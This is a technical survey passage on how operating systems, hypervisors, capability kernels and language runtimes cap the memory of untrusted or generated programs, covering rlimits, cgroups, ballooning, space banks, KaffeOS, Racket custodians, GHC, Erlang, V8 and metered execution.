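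The refusal is clean because it comes when the program requests memory, before the kernel has to find any pages. A C program gets a null pointer and a Python program gets a MemoryError, as happened with the self-extending list. A carefully written program can then free some data, or save its work and exit. The stack is an exception because it grows without an explicit request. When it hits the limit, the kernel sends a signal that normally kills the process.

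In setrlimit, the "soft limit" is the value the kernel enforces, and the "hard limit" is the highest value to which an unprivileged process can raise the soft limit. The terms are confusing because in most other contexts, a program that exceeds a soft limit slows down, and one that reaches a hard limit has its request refused or is killed. If the launcher lowers only the soft limit, the program can raise it again with a single call, and a program that writes new code may come to include that call. Lowering the hard limit too prevents this, because only a privileged process can raise the hard limit.

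Sandbox2, a Google library for running untrusted programs on Linux, uses these limits. It filters system calls, but Google's documentation notes that an attacker could still exhaust memory, so the sandbox applies tight limits by default. The sample configuration allows 4 GiB of address space, 300 seconds of processor time and 120 seconds of elapsed time. It also sets a 1 GiB file limit. A comment describes this as a cap on what the program writes to the filesystem, but the manual page describes it as the maximum size of a file, so a program could apparently save a thousand checkpoints of just under 1 GiB each.

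An address-space limit counts the addresses a program reserves, which can far exceed the memory it uses. Engines for WebAssembly, a bytecode format that browsers and servers run, commonly reserve at least 4 GiB of addresses for each program so that they can skip a bounds check on every memory access. Under Sandbox2's sample limit, such an engine might fail at startup even if the program needed only 10 MiB. Raising the limit to let it run also lets other programs fill that much physical memory. The limit also doesn't cover all the memory a process can use. Linux can keep files in memory, and a process that writes to one with ordinary file calls uses physical memory without enlarging its address space.

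A limit on the pages a process holds in RAM would suit these programs better. The manual page lists one, RLIMIT_RSS, but it has had no effect since Linux 2.4.30.

The other weakness is that the limit applies to each process separately. A new process inherits its parent's limits but starts with its own count, so a hundred copies of a script under a 4 GiB limit may take up 400 GiB between them. RLIMIT_NPROC caps the number of processes, but it counts all processes under the same user ID, which may include the supervisor, and the kernel doesn't enforce it for root. Sandbox2 can avoid the problem if its filter forbids the calls that create processes, because the whole program is then one process, but an AI agent that has to run compilers and tests can't work under that rule.

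### Charging a group of processes

In *Resource containers* (1999), Banga, Druschel and Mogul traced this kind of failure to a design assumption that the process could serve both as the unit of protection, which keeps programs out of each other's memory, and as the unit for tracking resource use. These units often differ. A web server may start a separate process to answer one request, or answer hundreds of requests inside one process. The researchers modified Digital UNIX so that a program could create a "resource container" for each activity. The kernel then counted the resources used by every thread working on that activity against its container, whichever process the thread belonged to.

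Linux control groups, or cgroups, set a similar limit on groups of processes. The groups form a tree, and a new process starts in its parent process's group, so a program can't escape the limit by copying itself. *Control Group v2*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the current version. The kernel counts each page toward the group whose process first used it. The count includes program data, cached file contents, network buffers and many of the kernel's own data structures. Reserved addresses don't count until a program writes to them. The documentation describes the count as "not completely water-tight", but it covers much more than an address-space limit does.

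A memory charge stays with the group that incurred it until the kernel frees the page, even if the process moves to another group. A supervisor that starts a candidate in its own group therefore has to move the candidate before loading a large dataset. Otherwise, the dataset will keep counting toward the memory use of the supervisor's group.

Each group has a soft limit, memory.high, and a hard limit, memory.max. Above memory.high, the kernel slows the group's processes and makes them reclaim their own pages, but it never kills them for exceeding it. At memory.max, the kernel tries to reclaim pages and, if that fails, runs the OOM killer inside the group. Both limits are off by default.

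### From 80 per cent of the quota to the kill

Suppose a group has a hard limit of 5 GiB and a soft limit of 4.5 GiB, and can put up to 0.5 GiB in swap. It contains a shell, a Python program and a helper process. The Python program leaks 256 MiB a second. When the trace begins, the group holds 4 GiB, of which 3.5 GiB is data and the rest is cached files. For simplicity, assume the kernel discards all the cached files before it swaps anything.

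| Program data | Cached files | Charged as memory | In swap | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 GiB | 0.5 GiB | 4.0 GiB (80%) | 0 | Nothing |
| 4.0 GiB | 0.5 GiB | 4.5 GiB (90%) | 0 | Starts throttling and discarding cached files |
| 4.5 GiB | 0 | 4.5 GiB (90%) | 0 | Starts moving data to swap |
| 5.0 GiB | 0 | 4.5 GiB (90%) | 0.5 GiB | Finds nothing more to reclaim and throttles harder |
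| 5.5 GiB | 0 | 5.0 GiB (100%) | 0.5 GiB | Kills the group |

The leak takes two seconds to get from the first row to the second. The last half gibibyte would also take two seconds at that rate, but throttling can stretch it to minutes. According to the kernel documentation, this delay is meant to give an outside process time to either grant the group more memory or end the job. Without such a process, memory.high only postpones the kill, and if there is no hard limit either, the program may hang almost indefinitely.

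Because of overcommit, the Python program gets no error code. It receives SIGKILL (signal 9), which no program can catch. The supervisor sees that this signal killed the process and can find out why in a file named memory.events. There the kernel counts how often the group exceeded each limit and how many of its processes the OOM killer ended. The supervisor has to read the file before it deletes the group.

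All three processes die together only if the operator has turned on memory.oom.group. Otherwise the kernel chooses one process to kill by score, most likely the Python program, and the shell may start it again. Even the group kill spares any process with an adjustment of −1000, so a candidate that inherited its supervisor's exemption survives this too. Writing "1" to another file, cgroup.kill, ends every process in the group, even if some are forking at that moment, so it is suitable for stopping a fork bomb.

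A program that keeps doubling a string stops at the same memory limit as one that leaks memory, because the kernel counts each page as the program uses it instead of checking usage periodically.

### Why the swap limit matters

The hard limit doesn't cover swap, which Linux limits separately. By default, a group can use all of the host's swap. When such a group reaches memory.max, the kernel can usually free memory by moving some of the group's pages to disk, so it doesn't need to kill a process.

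If the host in the example has 4 GiB of free swap and the operator leaves the swap limit at its default, the group can hold 8.5 GiB of data with only 4.5 GiB charged as memory. Suppose the program repeatedly scans all its data, as a garbage collector does. By the time it returns to the first page, the kernel may have moved that page to swap to make room for later ones. In the worst case, every scan reads all 8.5 GiB from disk, which takes about 18 seconds at 500 megabytes a second, compared with perhaps one second in memory. The program is then thrashing within its quota. Until a time limit ends it, it occupies its place in the search, keeps the disk busy, and uses up swap that other programs may need.

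Setting memory.swap.max to zero causes the group to be killed at its hard limit instead, but data the program rarely uses then has to stay in memory. That seems worthwhile for short-lived candidates, since killing one quickly frees the host for the next. Some thrashing is still possible, as it is on a host without swap.

### Limits that add up to more than the host has

A cgroup limit caps memory use but doesn't reserve any memory. Linux allows the limits of child groups to add up to more than their parent has, so twenty candidates can each have a 4 GiB limit on a 16 GiB host. If enough of them grow at once, the host runs out of memory even though every candidate is within its limit.

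The tree provides a remedy, because a page charged to a child also counts against every group above it. Suppose again that the system needs 1 GiB and the supervisor 3 GiB. The operator puts all twenty candidates under one parent group with a hard limit of 11 GiB and no swap. If two of them run away while the other eighteen hold 256 MiB each, the parent is full when each runaway reaches 3.25 GiB. The kernel then has to kill a process inside the parent group, probably one of the runaways. It can't kill the supervisor, which is outside the group. The operator can also use memory.min to keep the kernel from reclaiming the supervisor's pages when memory is short.

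### Virtual machines and balloons

A system VM receives a fixed amount of memory, which its operating system treats as physical memory. If a program inside uses all of it, the guest kernel runs short first. The guest kernel swaps to its virtual disk, then kills one of its processes or crashes. For the program, this is the same as running on a real machine with less memory. The host needs only the VM's size, and the guest's OOM killer can't kill the host's supervisor because it can end only processes inside the guest. The drawback is that each VM needs a whole operating system, plus memory for the hypervisor's records.

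A fixed allotment also wastes memory when a guest is idle. VMware's ESX Server therefore let the VMs' configured sizes add up to more than the machine had, so the hypervisor sometimes had to take memory back. Waldspurger (2002), in *Memory Resource Management in VMware ESX Server*, explained that this is hard to do from outside because only the guest's kernel has the information needed to identify the least important pages. The hypervisor may even move a page to disk just before the guest starts to swap out the same page. It then has to read the page back so that the guest can write it to disk again.

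Waldspurger's solution, called ballooning, puts a small driver inside the guest. To reclaim memory, the hypervisor instructs the driver to allocate pages and hold them. This makes memory scarce inside the guest, so the guest's kernel frees pages by its own rules, swapping some to its virtual disk if it must. The driver reports which pages it has received, and the hypervisor gives the physical memory behind them to another VM. To return memory, the hypervisor has the driver release its pages.

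In a file-server test, Waldspurger compared a 256 MB VM that a balloon had shrunk to 128 MB with a VM configured at 128 MB. The ballooned VM was 4.4 per cent slower, mainly because Linux sizes some of its tables by the amount of memory present at startup. With a 32 MB balloon, the difference was 1.4 per cent.

Ballooning depends on the guest's cooperation, which a containment mechanism shouldn't rely on. Someone inside the guest can remove the balloon driver, and the driver isn't running while the guest starts up. ESX Server therefore falls back on paging the guest's memory to disk itself, choosing pages at random to avoid clashing with the guest's own choices. By default, it starts ballooning when free memory falls below 4 per cent and switches to paging below 2 per cent. Below 1 per cent, it also stops every VM that holds more memory than its target.

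ESX Server guarantees against memory exhaustion by checking each VM before starting it. The VM starts only if the server can reserve its minimum size plus overhead in memory, and the difference between its maximum and minimum sizes on disk. In one of Waldspurger's experiments, five VMs had a combined maximum of 1,472 MB on a machine with 1 GB available to them. Their minimums totaled half of that, 736 MB, and their overhead was 160 MB, so the 896 MB of reservations fit in memory. Unlike Linux overcommit, this check ensures that every page a VM may fill already has a place in memory or on disk. The guests may become slow, but the hypervisor never has to kill one to supply memory it has already committed.

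### Kernels that make the parent pay

On Linux, a program can use memory freely until somebody sets a limit. In some other kernels, a program has only the memory that another program has given it. These kernels enforce this with *capabilities*, tokens that name an object and carry the right to use it. A program without the token for an object can't even make a request to use it.

KeyKOS, which began running production work on an IBM mainframe in January 1983, is an early example. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes "space banks" that allocate memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. A program holding a token for a bank can obtain pages, return them, or create an inferior bank with its own limit and pass that to a child. An inferior bank in effect takes its pages from the bank above it. Suppose a bank has 1,000 pages and two inferior banks with limits of 800 each. If one takes its full 800,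 the other can get only 200, despite its higher limit. A parent can also reclaim every page a bank has allocated, which recovers a child's memory without searching for it.

KeyKOS handles processor time with "meters", which also form a tree. On a mailing list, Schnabel (2019), in *Questions about KeyKOS*, asked whether a child meter could get more than its parent has. Mark Miller, who had studied the system but never used it, replied that it could claim more, but that every unit it used also counted against each meter above it. When a meter reaches zero, the process stops and the kernel calls the meter's keeper, which is another program. Bill Frantz, one of the original developers, added that the keeper belongs to whichever meter ran out and can refill that meter and resume the process.

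A KeyKOS program that requests a page from an exhausted bank doesn't get one. Many programs never request pages themselves, because a keeper for their address space supplies each page when they first access it. If the keeper can't get a page, the program remains stopped just before the instruction that needed it. The keeper can supply the page later, and the program then continues as if it had not been interrupted. Linux cgroups count memory against a limit in much the same way, but at the hard limit the kernel normally kills the process, and its work is lost.

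Space banks don't prevent thrashing, however. KeyKOS treats disk and main memory as a single store, so a page from a bank is a place on disk that the kernel loads into memory when a program needs it. A bank limits how much a program can store, while the kernel controls how much of that is in memory at any moment.

Miller names seL4 as a descendant of KeyKOS. At startup, the seL4 kernel keeps a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the rest to the first program as *untyped memory*, regions with no assigned purpose yet. To get a page, a new thread or even a table for translating addresses, a program has to convert part of a region it holds. A parent that gives its child a 64 MiB region therefore limits the child to 64 MiB, including the kernel's records about the child. The kernel won't use the same bytes for a second object until the first is gone. When a region is full, the conversion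 fails with an error code. The child can't exhaust the kernel's memory by creating threads, because each thread takes memory from the child's region. This closes the gap acknowledged in the Linux documentation, since the seL4 kernel has no separate supply of memory that a program can use up.

Genode, a framework for building operating systems that can run on seL4 and other kernels, turns the same principle into an account balance. It is still under development; Feske's *Genode Operating System Framework 26.05 Foundations* is its 2026 manual. Genode's *Resource trading* explains that at startup the lowest layer credits all available physical memory to one account and gives the account to the first program, called init. An earlier design document from Genode says that a parent creates each child out of its own quota and can later move quota in either direction. If a parent with quota P transfers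 x to a child with quota C, the new quotas are

P − x and C + x

and their sum is still P + C. Every quota in the system comes from such transfers, so together they can never exceed the balance at startup. A script that keeps relaunching itself would have to pay for every copy. If it has 256 MiB and each copy needs 20 MiB, it can afford twelve.

Programs also use memory through the services they call, such as the Go playground's Recorder. In Genode, a client that opens a session with a service can donate part of its quota, which the service uses to store the client's data. Feske (2020), in *Resource trading between client and server*, agreed with a user that the client should provide this memory even when client and server sit in different branches of the tree. But the user had found that opening a session failed if a parent in between had already given its whole quota to its children, so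 parents have to keep some in reserve.

A Genode program that reaches its quota can request more from its parent. In an example from *Genode* (2021), a small server running on seL4 had a quota of 54 capabilities, which Genode rations in the same way as memory. The server requested 4 more, and the example worked once the developer raised the quota to 58. The same program needed fewer capabilities on other kernels, so a quota that works on one platform may be too small on another.

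In Genode, a program's parent decides how to handle the program's requests for more memory. On the Genode mailing list, a user named Cedric considered what to do about a radio application that outgrew its memory quota. One option was to run it under a parent that kills and restarts it whenever it requests more memory.

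## How can one language runtime cap each program it hosts?

A language runtime that hosts many programs usually keeps all their objects in one heap, with one garbage collector to free them. Because the programs run in a single process, the operating system can cap their total memory but can't measure how much each one uses. If it kills the process, every program ends. To cap the programs separately, the runtime has to track each one's memory use itself.

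People run programs together in this way to save memory and time. The programs can share one copy of the runtime and its libraries, and can exchange data by passing a reference instead of copying it. But when the heap is full, the next request for memory fails, whichever program makes it. *Global process limit to prevent vm crash?*, a forum discussion among users of Elixir, a language that runs on Erlang's virtual machine, includes an example in which three processes use up 99.99 per cent of the memory. A fourth process then needs the rest to answer a simple web request, and killing it doesn't help because the other three still hold nearly all the memory.

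### Counting without changing the virtual machine

In 1998, Grzegorz Czajkowski and Thorsten von Eicken presented JRes, an early remedy for Java. It counts heap memory, processor time and network traffic for each thread or group of threads. The host sets a limit and supplies a callback, a function that JRes calls when a thread exceeds the limit.

JRes runs on top of an ordinary Java virtual machine (JVM). It rewrites a program's bytecode so that creating an object also updates a count. It must also subtract freed objects from the count, or a program that made and discarded many temporary objects would soon reach its limit. Both updates take time, so the slowdown depends mostly on the number of objects a program creates, not their size.

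Back, Hsieh and Lepreau, in *Processes in KaffeOS* (2000), objected that a layer of this kind can count only objects. It misses memory the virtual machine allocates for its own records about a program. It also can't count the work of collecting a program's garbage against that program, although an applet that produces enough garbage can keep a browser from doing anything but collecting it.

### A heap for each program

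Back and his colleagues changed the virtual machine instead, modifying Kaffe, a free JVM, to create KaffeOS. In KaffeOS, each hosted program is called a process, although they all run inside a single operating system process. Each KaffeOS process has its own heap, which the runtime can measure, limit and garbage-collect separately.

The hard part is getting the memory back when a process ends. An operating system takes back a dead process's pages, but in a Java runtime, a single reference from another program could keep a dead program's data in memory indefinitely.

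KaffeOS prevents this with a *write barrier*, a check that runs whenever a program stores a reference inside an object. The write succeeds if both objects are in the same heap, but fails with an exception if the reference would cross heaps in a way that could block reclamation, such as from one program's heap to another's. The designers called this failure a segmentation violation, after the equivalent fault in an operating system.

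Some references between heaps are legal, such as one from a program to a system object. For each one, the runtime records an exit item in the heap that holds the reference and an entry item in the heap it points to. The second heap's collector treats entry items as references in use, so it doesn't need to scan the first heap. An entry item disappears when its last matching exit item does.

KaffeOS also accounts for allocations inside the virtual machine. When one process creates another, the large object that represents the new process goes on the new process's heap, the creator's handle to it goes on the creator's heap, and the system's own heap gains only a small table entry. Java normally keeps one table of string constants for the whole virtual machine, so a program could exhaust the system's memory by adding strings to it. KaffeOS gives each process its own table, so comparing two strings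 by reference no longer works if they come from different heaps.

KaffeOS arranges memory limits in a tree, like the KeyKOS space banks. Its limits can be "hard" or "soft". Both cap memory use, but a hard limit also reserves the memory. If a parent has 100 MB and gives its child a hard limit of 40 MB, the parent has 60 MB left even if the child uses nothing. If the limit is soft and the child uses 10 MB, the parent has 90 MB left.

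### Stopping a program safely

A limit is useful only if the runtime can stop a program that exceeds it. Stopping a program in a shared runtime is dangerous because it may be changing data that other programs use. Suppose the runtime kills a thread that is adding an entry to a shared queue, after the thread has updated the count of entries but before it has linked in the new one. The next thread to use the queue finds one entry fewer than the count indicates.

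Back (2002), in *Isolation, Resource Management and Sharing in the KaffeOS Java Runtime System*, says Java stopped supporting forced termination because of this risk of corruption. Java still does not support it, and since Java 20, calling the old Thread.stop method only raises an exception in the caller.

KaffeOS separates user mode from kernel mode, as operating systems do, but without changing hardware privileges. The runtime can kill a process in user mode at any time. If the process is in kernel mode to change system data, the runtime delays the kill until it has finished. Kernel code also must not stop partway because of an internal error, and the designers treat any such failure as a kernel bug.

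Back and colleagues objected to some other researchers' suggestion of relying on Java's exceptions to clean up, because an exception in the middle of an update can still leave related data structures inconsistent. Delaying termination whenever a thread holds a lock doesn't work either, because a program could then avoid termination by never releasing a lock. I/O libraries and other trusted code can still run in user mode, since Java's type rules prevent a program from damaging them.

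After killing a process, KaffeOS merges its heap into the kernel heap and deletes its exit items, so the kernel's collector can free all of the process's memory. A program can still attack the system by creating and killing many heaps to keep the kernel busy, or by starting many threads so that the collector has to scan all their stacks. The designers accepted the stack scanning so that programs could share objects.

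### MemHog and the servlets

To test the design, Back and his colleagues used servlets, small Java programs that run inside a web server. One of them, MemHog, allocated memory in a loop and kept it all reachable. They compared three arrangements on an 800 MHz Pentium III with 256 MB of memory:

- KaffeOS, with a separate process for each servlet's engine.
- One IBM JVM for each servlet, with its heap capped at 8 MB.
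- One IBM JVM for all the servlets.

The researchers measured how long the well-behaved servlets took to answer 1,000 requests correctly, and restarted any JVM or KaffeOS process that crashed, as an administrator would.

When all the servlets shared one IBM JVM, MemHog caused memory errors in seemingly random places. Some interrupted code that was updating data the servlets shared. The data eventually became corrupt, and the servlet engine, or sometimes the whole JVM, crashed. On KaffeOS, MemHog shut down only its own servlet engine, and performance stayed about the same with or without it. KaffeOS was several times slower than the IBM JVM at running an ordinary servlet, but it gave better service when MemHog was present.

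Separate IBM JVMs also contained MemHog, but each took up about 2 MB at startup, and an attempt to start 100 left the machine unusable. That machine had 256 MB of memory, so the result doesn't carry over to a current server. The corruption in the shared JVM would happen however much memory the machine had.

The shared JVM's results improved as the number of servlets rose, because the scheduler gave MemHog a smaller share of the processor. The researchers rightly didn't count this as a defence, since an attacker could run more than one copy of MemHog.

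For well-behaved programs, KaffeOS was at most 11 per cent slower than Kaffe on a standard set of benchmarks. The write barrier accounted for less than 7 per cent, excluding garbage collection. A faster version of the barrier recorded in each object which heap it belonged to, which cut the check from 37 processor cycles to 11 but added 4 bytes to every object. A later prototype was at most 8 per cent slower, according to Back. These figures can't be applied directly to a commercial JVM, because IBM's was two to five times as fast as Kaffe and the same check takes up a larger share of the time in faster code, although a better compiler could also remove some checks.

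### Who pays for a shared object?

KaffeOS programs share objects through a shared heap. One program creates and fills the heap, and all of it counts against that program's memory limit. The runtime then fixes the heap's size, and the full size also counts against the limit of any other program that opens it. Objects in the heap can't refer to a program's private objects, because such a reference could keep the private objects in memory after the program ended.

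Splitting the charge for shared memory among the programs that use it has a worse effect than charging each program in full, because one program's exit raises the charge on the others. If four programs split 100 MB equally, each is charged 25 MB. When one exits, the charge on each of the other three rises to 33.3 MB. A program close to its limit could then exceed it without having allocated anything.

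Other designs count an object's memory against the program that created it. Wick, Flatt and Hsieh pointed out in *Reachability-Based Memory Accounting* that this goes wrong when cooperating programs pass data to one another, because an object may still count against its creator when only the recipient holds it. They proposed counting the object against the program that keeps it in memory.

*Memory Accounting Without Partitions* (Wick and Flatt, 2004) developed the idea for MzScheme, the core of the system now called Racket. Wick and Flatt wanted to avoid separate heaps because their programming environment, DrScheme, ran users' code inside itself and exchanged complex objects with it. In a design like KaffeOS's, transferring data could require copying it in full twice, once into the shared heap and once out of it.

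Racket groups threads, files and network connections under a *custodian*, which can shut them all down at once. Custodians form a tree, and shutting one down also shuts down those below it. As with cgroups, a program can't escape its memory limit by creating child custodians. It also can't raise the limit by setting a new one, because the old one stays in force.

The runtime measures each program's memory use during garbage collection, when it has to follow references from each thread anyway. Wick and Flatt's collector started with the threads of one custodian, marked every object they could reach and added up the sizes. It then moved to the next custodian and counted only objects it hadn't already marked, so each object counted once, even if several programs could reach it.

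Charging a shared object to every custodian that can reach it would mean visiting the object again for each one. With C custodians and R reachable objects, each collection could take up to C × R visits, or ten billion for a thousand custodians and ten million objects. A program could then slow the host down just by creating custodians. Counting each object only once slowed most of Wick and Flatt's benchmarks by 4 to 8 per cent, and none by more than 13 per cent.

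When two custodians hold the same object, the order of marking determines which one it counts against. The 2004 version marked children before their parents, so an object that both held counted against the child. Between siblings, the choice was arbitrary and could change from one collection to the next. Wick and Flatt suggested putting siblings that work together under one custodian and limiting them as a group.

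### Why Racket changed its rule

The child-first rule had already caused trouble in DrScheme. A user's program held references to the environment, which held references to all the other users' programs. The collector followed these references and charged whichever program came first for most of the objects in the system. The developers fixed this by changing five references, most of which led from the environment down to the programs.

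In December 2008 they reversed the order, so that memory reachable from both a parent and its child is charged to the parent. *Addendum for Memory Accounting without Partitions* (Flatt, 2009) explains that children could otherwise be charged for one another's memory. The old rule also made limits awkward to set. Suppose DrScheme uses 200 MB and a student's program should get 50 MB. If the student's program is charged for everything it can reach, its limit has to be 250 MB and has to change whenever DrScheme grows. If DrScheme is charged for the memory it holds, the limit for the student's program is 50 MB.

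The new rule creates a different gap. If a program can store its data where the parent can reach it, the data counts toward the parent's memory use and the program's limit never applies. This may have happened in *The limits of with-limits* (Metaxal, 2019), where a script builds a tree under a limit of 1,024 MB. The script checks whether memory use reaches four times that amount, and according to its comments, the limit fails. It declares a variable for the tree outside the limited code, so the parent could probably reach the whole tree.

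In 2013 a programmer found that a memory bound had no effect until he gave the limited code its own namespace, the table in which Racket looks up global names. Barzilay (2013), in *call-with-limits memory bound isn't actually bounding memory usage*, advised him to use Racket's full sandbox instead, because good isolation involves "a long laundry list of things to deal with." That advice seems right for code that nobody has read, because the parent-first rule works only if the host controls every place where a program can leave data.

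The runtime also enforces the limit late. According to Racket's *Custodians*, it usually checks the limit only after a garbage collection, then shuts down a custodian that is over it. The exception is some single allocations that are larger than the whole limit. In the documentation's example, a program with a limit of 1 MiB requests 4 MiB and gets an out-of-memory exception. The runtime may shut down several custodians after one collection, even if stopping one would have been enough. Shutting a custodian down doesn't free anything that a surviving program still holds.

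### Haskell counts what a thread allocates

The Glasgow Haskell Compiler (GHC) has a simpler mechanism, an allocation counter for each thread. The host sets the counter to, say, 500 MB, and every allocation reduces it. Freeing memory doesn't raise it. When the counter falls below zero, the runtime throws an AllocationLimitExceeded exception in the thread.

The counter limits the bytes a thread allocates over its lifetime, not the bytes it holds. A thread that builds a thousand temporary lists of 1 MB each, one after another, allocates 1,000 MB although it never holds much more than 1 MB. A 500 MB limit would stop it halfway. The limit also caps how much of its own heap data a thread can hold, since that can't exceed what it has allocated. The limit suits short jobs better than a server that runs for weeks.

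Simon Marlow, who added allocation limits, compared them to timeouts. A thread that exceeds its limit receives an exception and a small extra allowance so that it can clean up. If the thread catches the exception and continues, the limit triggers again, whereas a program can catch an ordinary timeout and carry on. The counter doesn't move while a thread is blocked or running foreign code, so it excludes memory that a C library allocates, for example. A loop that allocates nothing never reaches the limit, so stopping it requires a timeout.

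The counter includes the stack. *AllocLimitTest*, a test in Haskell's package archive, Hackage, sets a 10 MiB limit, runs a function that only deepens its stack, and checks that the thread receives the exception. But each thread has its own counter, so a host that lets a program start more threads has to limit those too.

GHC 9.14 still throws the exception by default, but it also lets the host supply a handler, through *System.Mem.Experimental*, that runs alongside the exception or replaces it. The handler could record the event or control whether the thread continues. If it lets the thread continue, the runtime removes the limit, and the host has to set it again. A handler that replaces the exception and only writes to a log would therefore leave the program with no cap.

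### Erlang and V8 copy most data

Erlang, a language from the telephone industry, runs large numbers of small processes inside one virtual machine. Each has its own heap and stack in a single block of memory, and according to Erlang's documentation, they grow towards each other. When they meet, the runtime collects that process's garbage, and if this doesn't free enough space, it enlarges the heap. When one process sends another a message, the runtime normally copies the contents into the recipient's heap. Because processes don't usually share data that they can change, killing one is much safer than killing a Java thread.

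A setting called max_heap_size caps a process's heap. The runtime checks it at the start of a garbage collection, after working out how much memory the collection will need. The check adds almost no work because the collector has to do most of that calculation anyway, according to a message in *Max heap size*, a 2016 mailing-list thread. In an example from the thread, a process builds a list of 10,000 numbers under a limit of 1,024 words, or 8 KiB on a 64-bit machine. The finished list would have needed 20,000 words, but the runtime killed the process when its total heap came to 1,219.

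One subscriber asked whether the runtime should instead send the process a message and leave the response to the process's code. Lukas (2016), in *Max heap size*, replied that part of the purpose was to kill the process before a resource-intensive garbage collection began, which requires an exit signal that the process can't intercept. Involving a second process would also cause a delay, and a reply in *Max heap size* warned that "by then it may be too late." The host can have the runtime log an error instead of killing the process, but then the setting no longer limits the process's memory.

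The cap doesn't count large binaries (blocks of raw bytes, such as files), because Erlang stores them outside the process heaps and lets processes share them. A user in *Spawn an elixir process w/ heap memory limits* found that a limit of 100,000 words didn't stop a process that held a 500 MB file. A patch that openSUSE distributes adds the option include_shared_binaries, which counts these binaries toward the limit. The option is off by default, so an operator who sets only a size still has no limit on downloads.

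V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, separates programs into *isolates*. Each isolate has its own heap and garbage collector, and several can run in one operating-system process. Code in one isolate can't hold a reference to an ordinary object in another, so messages between them copy the data. A host can cap each isolate's heap. As an isolate nears its cap, V8 can call a function supplied by the host, which may raise the cap slightly and tell V8 to stop the script. If the isolate exhausts its heap anyway, V8 aborts the whole process, including every other isolate in it.

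Node.js uses this mechanism for its worker threads and normally ends only the worker that exceeds its limit. The heap limits don't cover array buffers, which hold raw bytes outside the JavaScript heap, a gap much like the one for Erlang's binaries.

### One 100 MB table, two programs

Suppose programs A and B run under the same supervisor, and each holds 10 MB of private data. A creates a 100 MB table and gives B access to it. Assume neither has created any garbage, and ignore the runtime's overhead.

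| Scheme | A's charge | B's charge | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRes (charges the creator) | 110 MB | 10 MB | 120 MB |
| KaffeOS shared heap | 110 MB | 110 MB | 120 MB |
| Racket custodians | 110 MB or 10 MB | 10 MB or 110 MB | 120 MB |
| Haskell allocation counters | 110 MB | 10 MB | 120 MB |
| Erlang, table as a list | 110 MB | 110 MB | 220 MB |
| Erlang, table as a binary (default) | 10 MB | 10 MB | 120 MB |
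| V8, table as ordinary objects | 110 MB | 110 MB | 220 MB |
| V8, table in a shared array buffer | 10 MB | 10 MB | 120 MB |

Suppose A now discards its reference and B keeps the table. Under a rule that charges the creator, A stays charged for memory it can't free. KaffeOS credits A after A's collector runs, and Racket charges B at the next collection. Haskell's counters don't change, because A did allocate the bytes. In Erlang and V8, A's charge falls if it had its own copy, but there was no charge to remove for the binary or the shared buffer.

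The same rules have different effects when the supervisor creates the 100 MB table and lends it to twenty candidates. KaffeOS charges every candidate for the whole table, so each limit has to allow for it, and the charges total 2,000 MB for 100 MB of real memory. Copying the table into each candidate's heap uses 2,000 MB of real memory in addition to the original. Racket's current rule charges the supervisor, so each candidate's limit only has to cover its own data. This is the most convenient rule for a search, provided the candidates can't store anything in the supervisor's structures.

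### When the whole runtime still runs out

Current JVMs have no counterpart to KaffeOS's limits. One setting caps the heap for all threads together, and the standard HotSpot JVM can report how many bytes a thread has allocated but can't limit that number. When the heap is full, any thread that tries to allocate memory may get an OutOfMemoryError, including one of the host's. An operator can configure the JVM to exit at the first such error, which avoids continuing with corrupted data but ends every program in it.

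Runtimes that set a separate limit for each program can still run out of memory. If an Erlang virtual machine can't get memory for a process's heap, it exits with all its processes. GHC's runtime also ends the program when it can't get more heap. NobbZ, an Elixir user, recalled a single process taking down the entire virtual machine in Erlang's release 16 because its next heap was larger than the memory left. That release came before the max_heap_size setting, which sasajuric, another Elixir user, recommended as the remedy, though it is still optional.

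The limits can also add up to more memory than the runtime can spare, as they can on Linux. Suppose a runtime has 4,000 MB and hosts twenty programs with limits of 200 MB each. If all of them reach their limits, nothing is left for the runtime, or for binaries and foreign libraries that the limits don't count. A copying collector, which moves live objects to a new area before it frees the old one, may also need nearly 200 MB more while it collects a full heap. Racket's documentation warns that reliable shutdown requires a limit "much lower than the total amount of memory available", because a program can keep growing until the next collection.

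The machine can keep running after such a failure if the operator puts the runtime in a cgroup and runs the supervisor in a separate process. The hosted programs all stop together, but the supervisor can start a new runtime and load the last saved population.

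## How does metered execution put a price on memory?

Metered execution gives a program a budget and deducts from it for every instruction. The program stops when the remaining budget can't cover the next instruction. Unlike Haskell's allocation counter, this also stops a loop that allocates nothing, so one budget limits both running time and memory.

Suppose a program has a budget of G units, every instruction uses at least one unit, and an instruction that uses c units can allocate at most k × c bytes. The program then stops within G instructions and allocates at most k × G bytes in total. With a budget of one million units and a limit of 32 bytes per unit, it can never hold more than 32 MB.

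A single instruction with too low a charge breaks this guarantee. Suppose the meter charges one unit for joining two strings, whatever their length. The program that doubles a 1 KiB string until it reaches 64 GiB would then use only 26 units. The meter has to charge for the size of the result before the instruction runs. At one unit per 32 bytes, the last join alone would require about 2.1 billion units, and a budget of a million units would stop the string at 8 MiB.

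### Permits and rent

Telescript, a language General Magic sold in the 1990s, gave each program a budget of this kind. Its programs, called mobile agents, moved between computers while they ran, so a server had to execute code that strangers had written. *Have data, will travel*, a 1994 magazine article, describes the budget's unit, the teleclick. Each agent's owner paid for a fixed number of teleclicks, and the agent terminated when it had none left.

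*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes the permits that set these limits. A permit could cap an agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its computation. The agent's owner, the server it visited and the operator of that part of the network could each issue one, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. If it created other agents, it had to share its allowance with them, much as a child meter in KeyKOS draws on the meters above it. *Info on Telescript* (Johnson, 1994), a mailing-list post, relays a summary that calls permits crucial for stopping agents from making "a crash-limited number of clones of themselves".

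The Telescript engine destroyed an agent that exceeded its permit. To avoid this, an agent could place a tighter, temporary permit on itself, which only raised an exception when exceeded. In White's example, an agent limits itself to 90 per cent of its time and computation while shopping. If it exceeds that limit, it still has the other 10 per cent to travel home and report the failure.

Telescript limited size and computation separately, so it put no price on a byte. An earlier proposal, Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), did. It treats a computer as a market in which programs and large data objects pay for what they use. Owners of storage, called landlords, charge rent at a rate set by auction. An object that other objects rely on charges them a retainer and uses that income to pay its own rent. An object that fails to pay loses its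 place in memory.

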